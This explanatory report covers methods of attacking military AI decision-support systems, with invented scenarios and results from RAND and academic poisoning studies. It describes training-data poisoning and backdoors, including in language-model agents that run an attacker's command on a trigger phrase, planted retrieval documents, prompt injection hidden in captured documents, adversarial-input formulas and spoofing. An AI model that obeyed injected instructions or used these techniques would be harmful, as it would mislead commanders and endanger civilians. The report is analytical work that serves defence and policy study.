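# Attacking an Opponent's Military AI Decision Systems: Methods, Doctrine and Risks to Stability

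## What is an AI decision system, and what counts as attacking one?

An AI decision-support system is software that uses artificial intelligence to turn large amounts of data into assessments, warnings, targets or options for a human commander. It sorts satellite images, intercepted calls, radar tracks and written reports, and displays the results for an officer to act on. It does not fire weapons itself. A counter-AI operation is any action meant to corrupt, deceive, degrade or disable an opponent's AI system.

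Such operations are now a practical question because the software has spread quickly. The United States, China, Russia and Israel all use or are building it. Iran has reportedly used commercial AI models to find and target American bases (Probasco and Bresnick, *The Data Is the Target*, 2026).

### One report, from sensor to commander

*Fighting with Data* (Pfaff, 2026), a US Army War College monograph, opens with an imagined case. A sensor network picks up a group of armoured vehicles in a contested valley. A pattern-recognition model flags the formation as odd because it is too spread out for defence and too irregular for attack. Soldiers in the operations centre suspect a feint, or a screen for something more valuable nearby, such as air defences or a command post. They set the model to look for further signs, such as radio emissions and supply vehicle movements. Without prompting, the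 model also compares the formation with earlier intelligence reports. As more sensor data arrives, its estimate of the enemy's intent changes.

*AI Decision Support Systems*, by Brianna Rosen and Bill Anderson-Samways, explains the technology with a similar example that continues to the decision on a strike. The software combines intercepted communications between enemy commanders, satellite images of concealed vehicles and social media posts by civilians living nearby. It gives an analyst a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of the harm to civilians. The analyst picks one and asks for strike options, and the software pairs available aircraft or guns with munitions. When word comes that the target is about to move, the analyst asks for new options using only what is already in position, and the revised plan involves a weapon with a larger blast.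 A commander and a military lawyer then have to weigh the risk of losing the target against the greater danger to civilians.

The chain in both cases runs from sensor to data store, model, screen, staff officer and commander. An opponent can attack any part of it by feeding false signals to the sensor, planting bad data in the data store, tampering with the model or breaking into the network that serves the screen. The chain is fragile because each person or program mostly works from the output of the previous step and rarely sees the raw data. By the time a false radar track reaches the commander, it may be one line in a ranked list with a confidence figure beside it. Rosen and Anderson-Samways stress that although a human formally authorises the strike, the software has already shaped that choice.

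Later steps in the chain also affect earlier ones. Soldiers' questions change what the model searches for, and an armed force may keep the results to train a later model, so an uncaught error can become training data.

### What the software does

Computers have supported military decisions since the 1970s. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes how early systems used complex decision trees that specialists built by hand, and how developers have since moved to models that learn patterns from large amounts of data. An attacker who can influence the data a model learns from can influence its results, and this tampering is harder to spot than a change to a hand-written rule, which an engineer can read.

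Most of today's systems combine a few kinds of model. Some classify images and signals, picking out tanks, aircraft or soldiers in video or sifting radar, thermal, seismic and radio data. Others combine data from several sources and make predictions. Palantir, an American data company, sells MetaConstellation, a platform that Wood and colleagues describe as merging satellite, radar, acoustic, shipping and social media data and alerting users when conditions they have set are met. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, write briefings, answer questions in ordinary language and propose courses of action.

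Prediction is the weakest of these abilities. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) lists uses that companies and officials have proposed, including early warning of preparations for war and forecasts of which plan will succeed. It also notes that few tactical or operational models that aren't based on physics have been adequately validated. Forecasters can reliably predict the weather only a week or so ahead, even though it follows well-understood laws and is constantly measured, and an enemy general is harder to predict than the weather.

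Pfaff also distinguishes AI systems by whether people can check their output. If a classifier reports a tank, a soldier can open the image and look. Nobody can check in advance whether a plan drafted by a language model will work, and even its failure may not show that it was a bad plan, since it may have been the best one available. Corruption is therefore harder to detect in a planner than in a classifier, because a poor recommendation looks like an ordinary lapse of judgement. Even checking a classifier is harder than it sounds, as Pfaff concedes, and it gets harder as the number of targets grows.

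### How far armed forces rely on it

The United States has gone furthest in public view. Its main system, Palantir's Maven Smart System, combines data streams and intelligence for commanders and speeds up targeting. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that, according to two Pentagon officials at a September conference, Maven had about 50,000 users in January and more than 100,000 after Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran, began. They said it helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. The officials were promoting the system, and their total doesn't separate the targets Maven found from those it only passed along. But the Pentagon is clearly building around it. In March the deputy defense secretary ordered officials to make Maven a formal programme of record, which gives it a settled place in the budget. In October the Marine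 Corps opened it to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

Two other facts may matter more to an attacker than the number of users. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" earlier systems for analysing data, each of which could presumably have served as a fallback or a second opinion. Staffs have also shrunk. Pfaff cites a 2024 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which found that AI allowed the 20 people in one army corps's fire support staff to do work that had taken far more people during the Iraq War.

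Israel's war in Gaza illustrates what such software does when an army runs short of targets. Ben Daniel's *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (2026), an investigation for the magazine +972, argues that AI produced targets at unprecedented speed and made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. *İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze Şeridi'ndeki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale* (2026), a summary of the findings by the Turkish state news agency Anadolu, reports that the army's chief of staff told the cabinet 48 hours into the campaign that his forces had hit 1,500 targets. The prime minister asked why it was not 5,000, and the general replied that these were the approved targets. By this account, the AI systems came into use after that exchange, and by the 35th day the army was announcing 15,000 targets. If this is right, a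 shortage of approved targets had been limiting the bombing, and software removed that limit.

Russia's counterpart, Svod, is closer to a shared map than to an adviser. Its linked services show soldiers the air, electronic and engineering situation and let neighbouring units exchange target data. In an interview with Kommersant by Sotak (2026), *ИИ уже стал фактором военного превосходства* ("AI has already become a factor of military superiority"), deputy defence minister Dmitry Shcherbinin said that all six of Russia's force groupings were using Svod to some extent by September 2026. He insisted that it does not automate command. According to TASS's report on the interview, *Svod system data can be used to train military AIs*, he also said that the ministry stores everything Svod receives or generates, and that this material can train military neural networks and support AI-based decision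 systems. An opponent who slipped false reports into Svod now might therefore influence a Russian model that is trained later.

For China there is plenty of evidence, but most of it concerns announcements, tenders and prototypes:

- Norinco, a state arms maker, has built a system that took part in an army exercise. It dispatches drones, tracks targets and devises strike plans, and leaves the order to fire to people, according to Defense One's *New products show China's quest to automate battle* (2025).
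- In April 2026 aerospace researchers unveiled a set of cooperating language-model agents for satellite surveillance and targeting, the subject of The Star's *China unveils AI system to automate satellite targeting and surveillance* (2026).
- The military presented an "intelligent strike planning system" in August, which ranks targets and allocates resources for mass air strikes, as reported in Semafor's *China's military unveils AI system for coordinating air strikes* (2026).
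- The clearest case of actual deployment is modest. Janes, a defence publisher, reports that the air force has put an AI dispatch system aboard a YY-20 tanker aircraft, where it works out how much fuel nearby aircraft have left so that the crew can plan refuelling as they fly.

CSET researchers read the Chinese military's requests for proposals and found that it wanted decision support for both tactical targeting and strategic decisions based on open sources. Most of the contracts were small and ran for three to six months, which suggests the military was experimenting more than fielding systems at scale. CSET also found that the Chinese military values these systems as a way to make up for perceived weaknesses in its officer corps.

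That motive is hard to reconcile with the official position that human commanders make the final decision. In *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026) searched more than 145,000 articles from the Chinese military's newspaper and found that the number explicitly reserving the final decision for a human commander rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Lim relied on keywords, and an official newspaper shows what the military endorses, which may differ from what it does. Purges have removed five of the six men Xi Jinping appointed to the Central Military Commission in 2022, and an army short of experienced commanders has more reason to rely on the software.

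### Degraded or deceived

A counter-AI operation can leave a system degraded or deceived, depending on whether its users know it is failing. Users of a degraded system can see the failure, for example when the feed drops out, the map freezes, or the target list comes back empty or absurd. A deceived system produces wrong output that its users still trust.

Degradation slows the victim. Staff go back to telephones, paper maps and their own reading of the images, if they still can. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that repeated deference to software may erode officers' ability to make complex assessments by themselves, and a smaller staff has fewer people to do the work. But the victim knows its system is impaired and can be cautious. Under deception, staff keep working at full speed and with full confidence from information the opponent has partly falsified, so safeguards that depend on someone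 having doubts go unused.

The same technique can either deceive or degrade. False radar tracks deceive as long as nobody notices them. Once an operator spots them, the staff have a degraded system and possibly a worse problem, because they must work out how long the deception has been going on and which of last month's assessments to throw out. An attacker may be content with that outcome, since a commander who distrusts a sound system loses the use of it just as if it had crashed.

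Users can also misplace their trust in a system that nobody has attacked. Probasco and colleagues explain that models tend to fail when conditions differ from those of their training, and that operators do not always notice. A model that learned to recognise flooded buildings from overhead images of Houston might not work in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different. Users may also act on information they only partly trust. Under time pressure, people tend to accept a machine's recommendations and check them less, a habit psychologists call automation bias, so a staff officer may half suspect a feed and act on it anyway. The distinction between a degraded system and a deceived one is therefore less clear in practice than in definition, but it still marks the main difference in risk.

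### What falls outside

Attacks on autonomous weapons are a related but separate subject. Probasco and colleagues distinguish decision support, where a human uses AI to make a decision, from physical control, such as guiding a missile in its last seconds or steering a drone swarm. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons similarly covers fully and semi-autonomous weapons, and Rosen and Anderson-Samways criticise it for leaving out software that analyses intelligence or recommends targets. Fooling a drone's guidance spoils that drone's mission, and perhaps those of other drones with the same software. Corrupting a target list can misdirect every crew that works from it, and a human will have approved each strike. Some products combine both functions, such as Norinco's system, which plans strikes and also sends out the drones. Only its planning side is decision support.

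Sabotage of a rival's AI research targets a laboratory or data centre to stop or delay a more capable model, whereas a counter-AI operation targets a system that an armed force is using or about to use. The two can overlap where armies buy commercial models. Maven reportedly incorporates Claude, a model from the American company Anthropic, so someone who tampered with a commercial model during its training might also affect a military system.

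### Why these attacks matter in a crisis

Crisis stability means that neither side in a crisis has reason to strike first for fear of being struck. Attacks on AI decision systems could weaken it because leaders would judge the danger of a strike partly from assessments that their opponent may have corrupted, and because a government that sees its decision systems failing may fear that it will soon be unable to respond at all.

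Attribution means establishing that an attack took place and who was responsible. With decision systems, even establishing that an attack took place is hard, because a successful deception goes unnoticed and an ordinary malfunction can look the same. Secrecy makes this harder for outsiders. The Star reports that how American targeting systems operate remains strictly classified, and that the February 2026 bombing of a primary school in southern Iran, which killed more than 200 children, raised public concern about AI's potential role in war crimes. Stale data, a faulty model, human error or deliberate interference could each put the wrong building on a target list.

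Signalling means acting to convey one's intentions, resolve or limits to an opponent, and it works only if the opponent interprets the act roughly as intended. CSET's researchers argue that if the Chinese military uses AI to interpret world events from open sources, Washington has to rethink how it signals, deters and manages crises. If a fleet turns back to show restraint, for example, a Chinese commander might learn of it only through a machine-written summary that leaves out the reason. Attacking the system that writes the summary makes the commander's information even less reliable, and an attack meant as a warning fails if the victim never notices it.

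## How do poisoning, spoofing and hacking of these systems work?

An opponent can attack the chain from sensor to commander, or start earlier by attacking the data a developer uses to build the model. These attacks differ in what access the attacker needs, when they take effect, whether anyone can reverse them, and whether the victim is likely to notice. Reversing an attack can mean that the attacker calls it off or that the victim repairs the damage. Neither side can switch off what a model has already learned the way an operator can switch off a radio jammer.

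An invented case shows how three of the routes work. An army has a model that counts armoured vehicles in satellite images of a border region. If the count in any sector rises by more than ten between satellite passes, the decision-support system alerts the commander. A neighbouring state wants to move ninety tanks into the northern sector without setting off the alert.

### Poisoning the training data

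A classifier learns from labelled examples. To build the vehicle counter, a contractor collected thousands of image fragments, and its staff labelled each one "tank", "truck" or "nothing". Training software then adjusted the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until its guesses matched the labels. Nobody gave the model a definition of a tank, so it depends entirely on the examples. Data poisoning means planting corrupted material in the data a model learns from or looks up.

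In label flipping, the simplest form of poisoning, the attacker leaves an image unchanged but gives it a false label. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026) gives the example of enemy vehicles labelled as civilian trucks, which would lead a drone-image model to under-report threats. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a classification of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, explains that ruining a model's overall performance may take a large percentage of false labels, and that the fall in accuracy usually reveals the attack. A narrower attack takes less poisoned data. An attacker might spoil only the recognition of one type of tank in snow, which would barely change the model's overall score.

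A backdoor is hidden behaviour, planted in a model, that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Vassilev and colleagues trace the method to a 2017 experiment in which researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels. The classifier learned to link the patch with the false label. Such an attacker has to plant the link during training and later show the finished model the trigger.

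In the invented case, the neighbour recruits someone at the labelling contractor, who makes sure that tanks with a certain mark on the turret roof are labelled "truck". The model learns to recognise tanks, but it also learns to classify any tank with the mark as a truck. The army tests the model on images without the mark, finds that it counts well and puts it into service. The model shows no sign of a problem for a year, until the crews of ninety tanks paint on the mark and drive into the northern sector. The model counts them as trucks, so the tank count there stays the same. Hershkovitz points out more generally that a poisoned model can receive full operational certification because it performs normally on clean test data.

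Training data can also be poisoned without an insider. Three researchers at the US Army Cyber Institute, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, imagine a state that paints a red star on any armoured vehicle it expects foreign sensors to photograph. An opponent's model trained on those images learns that enemy vehicles have red stars. In wartime, the state sends out vehicles without stars to avoid detection, and it can paint stars on civilian vehicles so that the model classifies them as military. The example is idealised, because a model trained on varied images would also learn the shapes of hulls and turrets, so a missing star might lower its confidence without preventing it from recognising the vehicle.

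Poisoning a model may take little material. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) found that about 250 planted documents could install a backdoor in language models of very different sizes, although the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so developers can't count on a bigger dataset to dilute the poison. But the main backdoor in these experiments only made the model produce gibberish. Planting something subtler, such as a slanted reading of an enemy's intentions, could be harder.

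After training, the attacker cannot withdraw the poison and can only avoid showing the trigger. The victim has to find the bad examples, remove them and retrain the model. Lohn (2020), in *Hacking AI*, warns that engineers often cannot patch such flaws as they would ordinary software. When Souly and colleagues kept training a poisoned model on clean data, the backdoor faded only slowly.

An attacker can also distort a model gradually. Engineers retrain many models on new data because conditions change, which gives an opponent repeated chances to corrupt them. Vassilev and colleagues describe attack detectors in industrial plants that engineers retrain on recent sensor readings. If an attacker imitates a corrupted sensor's readings during retraining, the detector learns to accept them and later treats a real attack as normal. Lohn calls a similar trick "creating false precedent." Before releasing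 malicious software, an attacker distributes harmless code that resembles it, so that an AI-based antivirus program learns to trust code of that kind.

A state could poison a warning model by holding large, harmless exercises near a border until the model treats a massed brigade as routine. Every image would be genuine, so a search for falsified data would find nothing. This kind of poisoning overlaps with ordinary military deception. Egypt used repeated exercises to dull Israeli analysts' suspicions before it attacked in October 1973. Restoring an older version of the model helps only if the victim knows roughly when the distortion began.

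### Corrupting what a language model reads

Language models in decision-support systems often use retrieval-augmented generation. When an officer asks a question, the software searches a store of documents and gives the best-matching passages to the model, which writes an answer from them. This keeps answers current without retraining, but it also lets anyone who can add to the store influence the answers. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that such an attacker need not tamper with the model or the user's question.

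A planted document must rank high enough in the search for the software to select it, and it must push the answer the way the attacker wants. Some attackers target one question they expect, such as the readiness of a particular unit, while others try to influence the answers to every future question on a topic. The document stays in the store and can affect each new query. A filter that looks for strange text may miss it because it reads like ordinary prose. Xu and colleagues also describe attacks on software that keeps notes of its own past work, where a false record can affect the software's later plans.

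How much access an attacker needs depends on where the store gets its contents. Planting a false report among an army's internal documents takes an intrusion or an insider, but planting one on a public website requires very little access. The Chinese military is interested in decision support based on open sources, which would expose any military that used it to this kind of planting. If someone finds the false report, deleting it ends the attack unless officers have already copied its claims into briefings that were added to the same store.

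In prompt injection, an attacker hides text in material that a language model reads, and the model follows the text as an instruction. Vassilev and colleagues explain that this works because the model receives instructions and data through the same channel. If a web page contains an order, nothing in the structure of the input marks it as data rather than an instruction. They compare the flaw to a decades-old one in databases, in which a hacker types a command into a field meant for a name.

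Researchers have used injected instructions to make models summarise sources wrongly, hide some of them, or stop using a search tool. They can put the instructions in parts of a page that a human reader never sees. If the software can also act, for example by sending messages or running code, an injected order could redirect those actions. Isolating a military network from the internet gives only limited protection, because intelligence staff still have to read what the enemy writes, including captured documents and intercepted messages. An enemy who expects a document to be captured can put instructions for a model in it.

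The attack takes effect when the model reads the text. A user who sees only the summary may suspect nothing, but anyone who checks the raw source text has a good chance of finding the instruction.

### Adversarial inputs

An adversarial input is crafted to make a finished model err, without changing the model. The usual way to find one borrows a calculation from training. During training, software works out which way to nudge each parameter so that the model's error falls. The attacker leaves the parameters alone and asks which way to nudge each pixel of the image so that the error rises:

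$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $y$ its correct label and $\theta$ the model's parameters. $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The gradient, $\nabla_x L$, shows whether brightening each pixel would raise or lower the loss, and by how much. The sign function keeps only the direction. Every pixel then changes by the same small amount, $\varepsilon$, in the direction that increases the loss, producing the altered image $x'$. Each change may be invisible to a person, but thousands of them push the model's answer the same way, so their effects add up.

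Lohn applied this step repeatedly to a photograph of Healy Hall, a building at Georgetown University. A standard image classifier first labeled it a castle with 85.8 percent confidence. After a series of tiny changes, the classifier labeled it a triceratops with 99.9 percent confidence, though the photograph looked the same to a human.

The formula assumes that the attacker knows the model's parameters, which an armed force will try to keep secret. Vassilev and colleagues describe two ways around this. An attacker who can submit images and see the model's outputs can estimate the slopes by trial, and recent methods typically need fewer than a thousand queries. An attacker who cannot submit images can build a substitute model and craft an input that fools it. That input often works on the real model too, apparently because models trained for the same task draw similar boundaries between categories.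 An article from the Modern War Institute suggests a slower way of probing a military system, by sending out different vehicles and watching which ones provoke a response.

In the invented case, the neighbour can't edit the army's satellite images, so it has to change how its tanks look from above. Researchers have made physical objects that fool AI models, including printed spectacle frames that mislead face recognition and stickers that mislead road-sign classifiers, but such objects have to work from different distances and angles and in changing light. Suppose the neighbour trains a substitute model on commercial satellite images and uses it to design a pattern, which it prints on covers for its tanks. A tank fills only a few hundred pixels even in a sharp commercial image, so fine detail would blur away and the pattern would have to be coarse. The army's model might then count nothing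 in the northern sector, but the attack would fail if an analyst opened the image and saw ninety large objects under peculiar covers.

Cruder methods can also work. If a model learned from pictures of tanks in desert paint, repainting the tanks for woodland may be enough to fool it. Either way, the effect lasts only while the sensor sees the altered object. The model itself is unchanged, so the victim has no tampered file to find and the attacker can use the same weakness again.

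### Spoofing, decoys and altered signatures

Spoofing means feeding sensors or receivers false signals that look real. For example, a satellite-navigation receiver works out its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. If a transmitter on the ground sends stronger imitations, the receiver calculates the wrong position. A drone with that receiver may photograph a real tank but report it kilometres from its true location, and the decision-support system will map it in the wrong place. A device can also spoof radar by returning a delayed copy of a radar pulse, which makes the radar show an aircraft where there is none.

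Jamming drowns the real signal in noise, so it usually degrades the victim's system visibly, whereas spoofing aims to deceive. Kunertova (2026), in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, writes that electronic warfare can have reversible, nonlethal effects but is limited by range, power, antennas and the need for detailed knowledge of the enemy's signals. The attacker must be within transmitting range and keep transmitting.

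Decoys alter the scene that a sensor records. An ordinary camera records reflected light, a thermal camera records heat, and a radar satellite records the echo of its own microwaves. The pattern an object produces in each is its signature. An inflatable tank may look right in a photograph but have no warm engine and return a weak radar echo, so a good decoy imitates a tank's heat and radar echo as well as its shape. Netting and insulating covers conceal a real tank by weakening its signatures until it resembles its surroundings.

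To use decoys, the neighbour sets out ninety dummy tanks eighty kilometres to the south, and the jump in the count there sets off the alert. The model is working as designed, counting things that look like tanks, so the neighbour does not need to know how it works. If the commander sends reserves south, fewer troops will be in the north to respond when the alert later sounds there. The Allies misled German analysts in much this way before the Normandy landings, with a fictitious army under General Patton. A human analyst might wonder why a tank brigade has left no tracks in the mud, but a model that only counts tanks will not check for tracks, and the staff may be too small to check every image.

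Combining several kinds of sensor makes deception harder, because a dummy that looks real on camera may not look real on radar. Shaza Arif, writing in The Forge, an Australian defence publication, recommends independent types of sensor for this reason, but also warns that tampered data can harm systems that merge sources. If an attacker fools two sensors, the matching readings may raise the system's confidence in the false report.

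Attackers can also blind the sensors. The experts Kunertova consulted named this among the most likely actions against military AI, along with spreading misinformation, damaging undersea cables and spying on suppliers' laboratories.

### Breaking into networks, model files and suppliers

An attacker inside the victim's network has the most direct options. The vehicle counter's output is stored in a database before it reaches the commander's screen, and an intruder who can edit the database can change the count without knowing anything about AI. Intruders can also delay data, delete targets from a list or shut the service down. Kunertova argues that military AI does not create new kinds of vulnerabilities, but that the consequences change once commanders depend on the software. An intruder needs intelligence beforehand about which datasets and processing centres matter, and may find it hard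 to tell in real time whether the operation is working.

Intruders can also steal a copy of a model's parameters without altering anything, so the victim sees no malfunction. They can then use the gradient method directly on the copy and test patterns in private until one works.

A trained model is stored as a file of parameters, and an attacker who can edit that file can change the model's behavior without poisoning its training data. Hershkovitz describes a compromised contractor who changes a model so that it classifies any image containing a small symbol as "friendly". This works much like a backdoor planted through training data, but an audit of the data would find nothing wrong. Inspecting the file would not help much either, because it may hold billions of unlabeled numbers.

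An attacker who compromises one supplier may affect all of its customers. Developers often adapt a model that another company has trained, and Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which a backdoor in the original model survived this adaptation and even additional safety training. A company that rents out computing power for training could alter the training process itself, down to the random numbers it uses. An army can recover by restoring a clean copy of the model, but there may be no clean copy if the supplier's original was already corrupt.

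Intruders often start by targeting a person. Participants in Kunertova's study judged humans the most vulnerable part of military AI, because people fall for personalised phishing messages and other manipulation. The participants rated computing power the least vulnerable.

### Exhausting or destroying the computing power

An attacker who can send inputs to a model can slow it down by choosing ones that use as much computation and electricity as possible, which is called an energy-latency attack. The attacker can also use a prompt injection to make a language model complete a long, pointless task before it answers. The victim may blame the slowdown on heavy use. Service recovers once the inputs stop, but in a fast battle a target list that arrives twenty minutes late may be useless.

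Physical attacks target the equipment. Kunertova lists sabotage of a data centre's power or water cooling, damage to undersea cables, interference with chip supplies, and backdoors in components from vendors. High-power microwave weapons can disable electronics, and so can the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion, whose effects range from interruptions of a few seconds to permanent damage. If cables are cut, a headquarters that depends on a distant data centre loses the model even if the data centre is intact, while a vehicle that carries its own processor can keep working.

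### Access, timing, reversibility and visibility

The last column of the table assumes a competent victim that tests its models and monitors its networks but does not have people check every output.

| Route | Access the attacker needs | When it takes effect | Can it be reversed? | Will the victim notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False training labels | Influence over the people or systems that label data | When the model enters service | Victim must find the bad examples and retrain | Probably, if the damage is broad; unlikely if it is narrow |
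| Backdoor through training data | Influence over training data, then a way to show the trigger | When the trigger appears, perhaps years later | Attacker can leave it unused; victim must retrain or replace the model | Unlikely before use |
| Slow distortion | Influence over what the victim collects | Gradually, with each retraining | Difficult, unless the victim knows when it began | Unlikely |
| Corrupted reference documents | Ability to place text in a source the software searches | At the next relevant question | Victim can delete the text; earlier answers remain | Only if someone checks the source |
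| Prompt injection | Ability to place text where the model will read it | When the model reads it | Victim can delete the text; completed actions may stand | Sometimes, from odd output or a look at the raw text |
| Adversarial input | Control of the input or the object in view, plus knowledge of the model or a similar one | At once, while the input is present | Yes, by withdrawing it; the weakness remains | Only if a person or another sensor checks |
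| Jamming or blinding | A transmitter or other device within range | At once | Usually, by switching it off, unless the sensor suffers damage | Yes |
| Spoofed signals | A transmitter within range and knowledge of the signals | At once | Yes, by ending transmission | Sometimes, through cross-checks |
| Decoys and altered signatures | Control of the ground or the objects in view; none to the model | When the sensor next looks | Yes, by removing them | Sometimes, on close inspection |
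| Network intrusion | A way into the network and knowledge of its layout | When the intruder chooses | Usually, from clean backups | An outage, yes; a changed number or a theft, often not |
| Tampered model file or supplier | Access to the file, the supplier or the training service | On installation or when a trigger appears | Yes, if a clean copy exists | Unlikely before use |
| Overloaded computing | Ability to send inputs | Within seconds or minutes | Yes, by stopping the inputs | Yes, as slowness; the cause may be unclear |
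| Destroyed computing | Weapons or saboteurs within reach | At once | Only by repair or replacement | Yes |

The attack methods that stay hidden longest are also hard for the attacker to control. A year after planting a backdoor in the vehicle counter, the neighbour cannot be sure that the army still uses that model and hasn't retrained it on clean images. It also cannot fully test the backdoor without showing the trigger to a satellite. It may therefore prepare the dummy tanks as well.

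## How well have such attacks worked in tests and in war?

These attacks work very well in the laboratory but have worked much less well outdoors. Most of the wartime evidence concerns decoys, which armies used long before they had AI. Nobody has published a test of an attack on a decision-support system that an armed force uses.

### RAND's tests of recognition software

In 2022 RAND, an American research institute that does much of its work for the Pentagon, published the fullest public set of tests. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, imagines an army searching for one valuable enemy vehicle with cameras, imaging radar and intercepted voice traffic. Software searches all three feeds, and people review only the items it flags. The enemy wants the software to miss the vehicle. The team left decoys for later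 work and excluded hacking, so the enemy could change objects and signals in the world but not data inside the army's network.

The team first measured how much an attacker gains from knowing the model. It trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of about 60,000 pictures, each 32 pixels square and showing one of ten things, such as a dog or a truck. The classifier labelled 73 percent of unaltered pictures correctly. The team then attacked it by altering every pixel slightly, using the gradient method. For attacks made without the model's parameters, the team worked out the changes on a stand-in model.

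| What the attacker knew | Accuracy after the attack |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the parameters | 8 percent |
| The training data and the model's design | 10 percent |
| The training data only | 16 percent |
| The design only | 15 percent |
| Neither | 18 percent |

Guessing among ten categories would score 10 percent, so even the attacker who knew least left the classifier little better than chance. Complete secrecy raised the classifier's accuracy under attack by only ten points. The 18 percent result may overstate the attack's effectiveness, though. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the pictures in CIFAR-10 are so alike that a stand-in model closely resembles its target. When they blurred the stand-in's training pictures to imitate an attacker with a different camera, the classifier's accuracy rose only to 20 percent.

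The team then tested the attack outdoors. A drone filmed a Jeep driving through foliage and high desert from heights of up to 400 feet, with and without printed patches on the vehicle and along its route. The team ran three detection models on the footage and had designed the patches with complete knowledge of those models. When it pasted the patches into images digitally, detection fell to nearly zero. The printed patches worked only up to about 100 feet, where they could still make the software detect the Jeep as two objects. Above that height, the camera could no longer make out the pattern.

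Reconnaissance aircraft fly far higher than that and may look from hundreds of kilometres away. Zhang and colleagues estimated that a patch would need to be at least the size of a football field to work at such distances, too large for anything that moves. They added that even a patch that fooled the software 99 percent of the time would fail against video, because at 30 frames a second the software would still identify the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds, often enough to track it. But this calculation treats frames as independent. Successive frames are nearly identical, so a patch that fools one will probably fool the next, and the gaps in the track could be much longer.

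The laboratory and field results differ because the attacker controlled different things. In the classifier experiment, the attacker controlled every pixel, so the result shows how badly a model fails once an attack reaches it. In the flights, the attacker relied on printed patches, which were altered by ink, sunlight, distance and a camera on someone else's aircraft. The digital patches showed that the detection models were no more robust outdoors; they held up because the printed attack didn't reach them intact. RAND's reassuring finding therefore holds only if the enemy stays outside the network. An intruder who can edit images between the sensor and the model doesn't need a printed patch, and could expect something closer to the laboratory results.

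With radar and voice, simple methods were at least as practical as sophisticated ones. One team simulated corner reflectors, which are cheap metal shapes about a foot wide that bounce a radar pulse straight back and appear as a bright spot. Placing reflectors at the centre of vehicles lowered the model's combined score for finding and identifying the vehicles from 57 percent to 32 percent. Scattering them at random had no effect. Retraining the model on images with reflectors restored the score to 56 percent. Reflectors also give away their own position, since a bright spot usually means something man-made.

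Software that identified Mandarin speakers from recordings was right 82 percent of the time on average. A sophisticated adversarial alteration lowered that to 70 percent, plain static to 56, and a reduction in the recording's sampling rate to 32. Even a one-tenth cut in the rate, which a listener would not notice, seriously reduced accuracy. The sophisticated method also made software transcribe a recording of "we plan on retreating" as "continue forward", with no audible change. But when the team sent clips over a real radio link, static made the altered and untouched recordings equally impossible to transcribe. By then, newer attacks on voice software had succeeded over the air in quiet rooms without access to the model. Zhang and colleagues thought speech was the area where AI might add the most new risk.

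They concluded that adversarial inputs designed to hide objects pose less risk to the Pentagon than academic papers imply, because cheaper methods often work better, and that combining several kinds of sensor reduces the risk further. The tests support this for hiding from overhead sensors. They don't show how well decoys, intrusions or poisoned data work, and the models tested are now several generations old.

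### How much poison a language model needs

An attacker can also compromise a model from a distance by planting documents in its training data. In 2025, Souly and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and found that about 250 planted documents could install a backdoor at any of these sizes. A hundred documents were too few, and 250 made up 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training text. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the text, such as 0.1 percent, which is an impractical volume for a large model. The team saw the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later and smaller round of training that adapts a model to a task. The attack's success there depended on the number of poisoned examples, even when the amount of clean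 data grew a hundredfold.

The team did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first round of training survives the later rounds that turn a raw model into a usable product, but Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) did in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens (word fragments) of web text, 0.1 percent of it poisoned. They then used ordinary, clean further training to turn the models into agents, programs that carry out tasks by issuing commands on a computer. When the trigger was an ordinary phrase that could appear in a user's request, the largest agent issued the attacker's command in 50.9 percent of attempts. For 92.7 percent of requests, it did so at least once in 32 attempts. It behaved normally without the trigger and scored as well as a clean model on tests of ability. Larger models were more susceptible.

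Hu and colleagues' attack failed completely in all five runs with 250 poisoned documents. So the fixed-number result has not carried over to a backdoor that makes an agent act and has to survive the full course of training. Poisoning 0.1 percent of the text took about half a million documents, judging by their count of 50,000 for 0.01 percent. In a single run with 2,500 documents and a rarer trigger, the largest model issued the command at least once for 1.4 percent of requests. That is a weak result, but it might be enough for an attacker who needs only one success among thousands of users.

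The attacker also has to get the documents into the training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates the odds for comments posted on ordinary websites. The researchers simulated the posting to avoid harming real sites, then ran the pages through one openly published pipeline for preparing training data. Only 3.4 percent of the pages in their sample carried comments, and filters removed most of the text planted on those pages. About 0.13 percent of attempts would reach the final dataset. At that rate, placing 250 documents would take a hundred thousand or more attempts, which automated posting could plausibly make.

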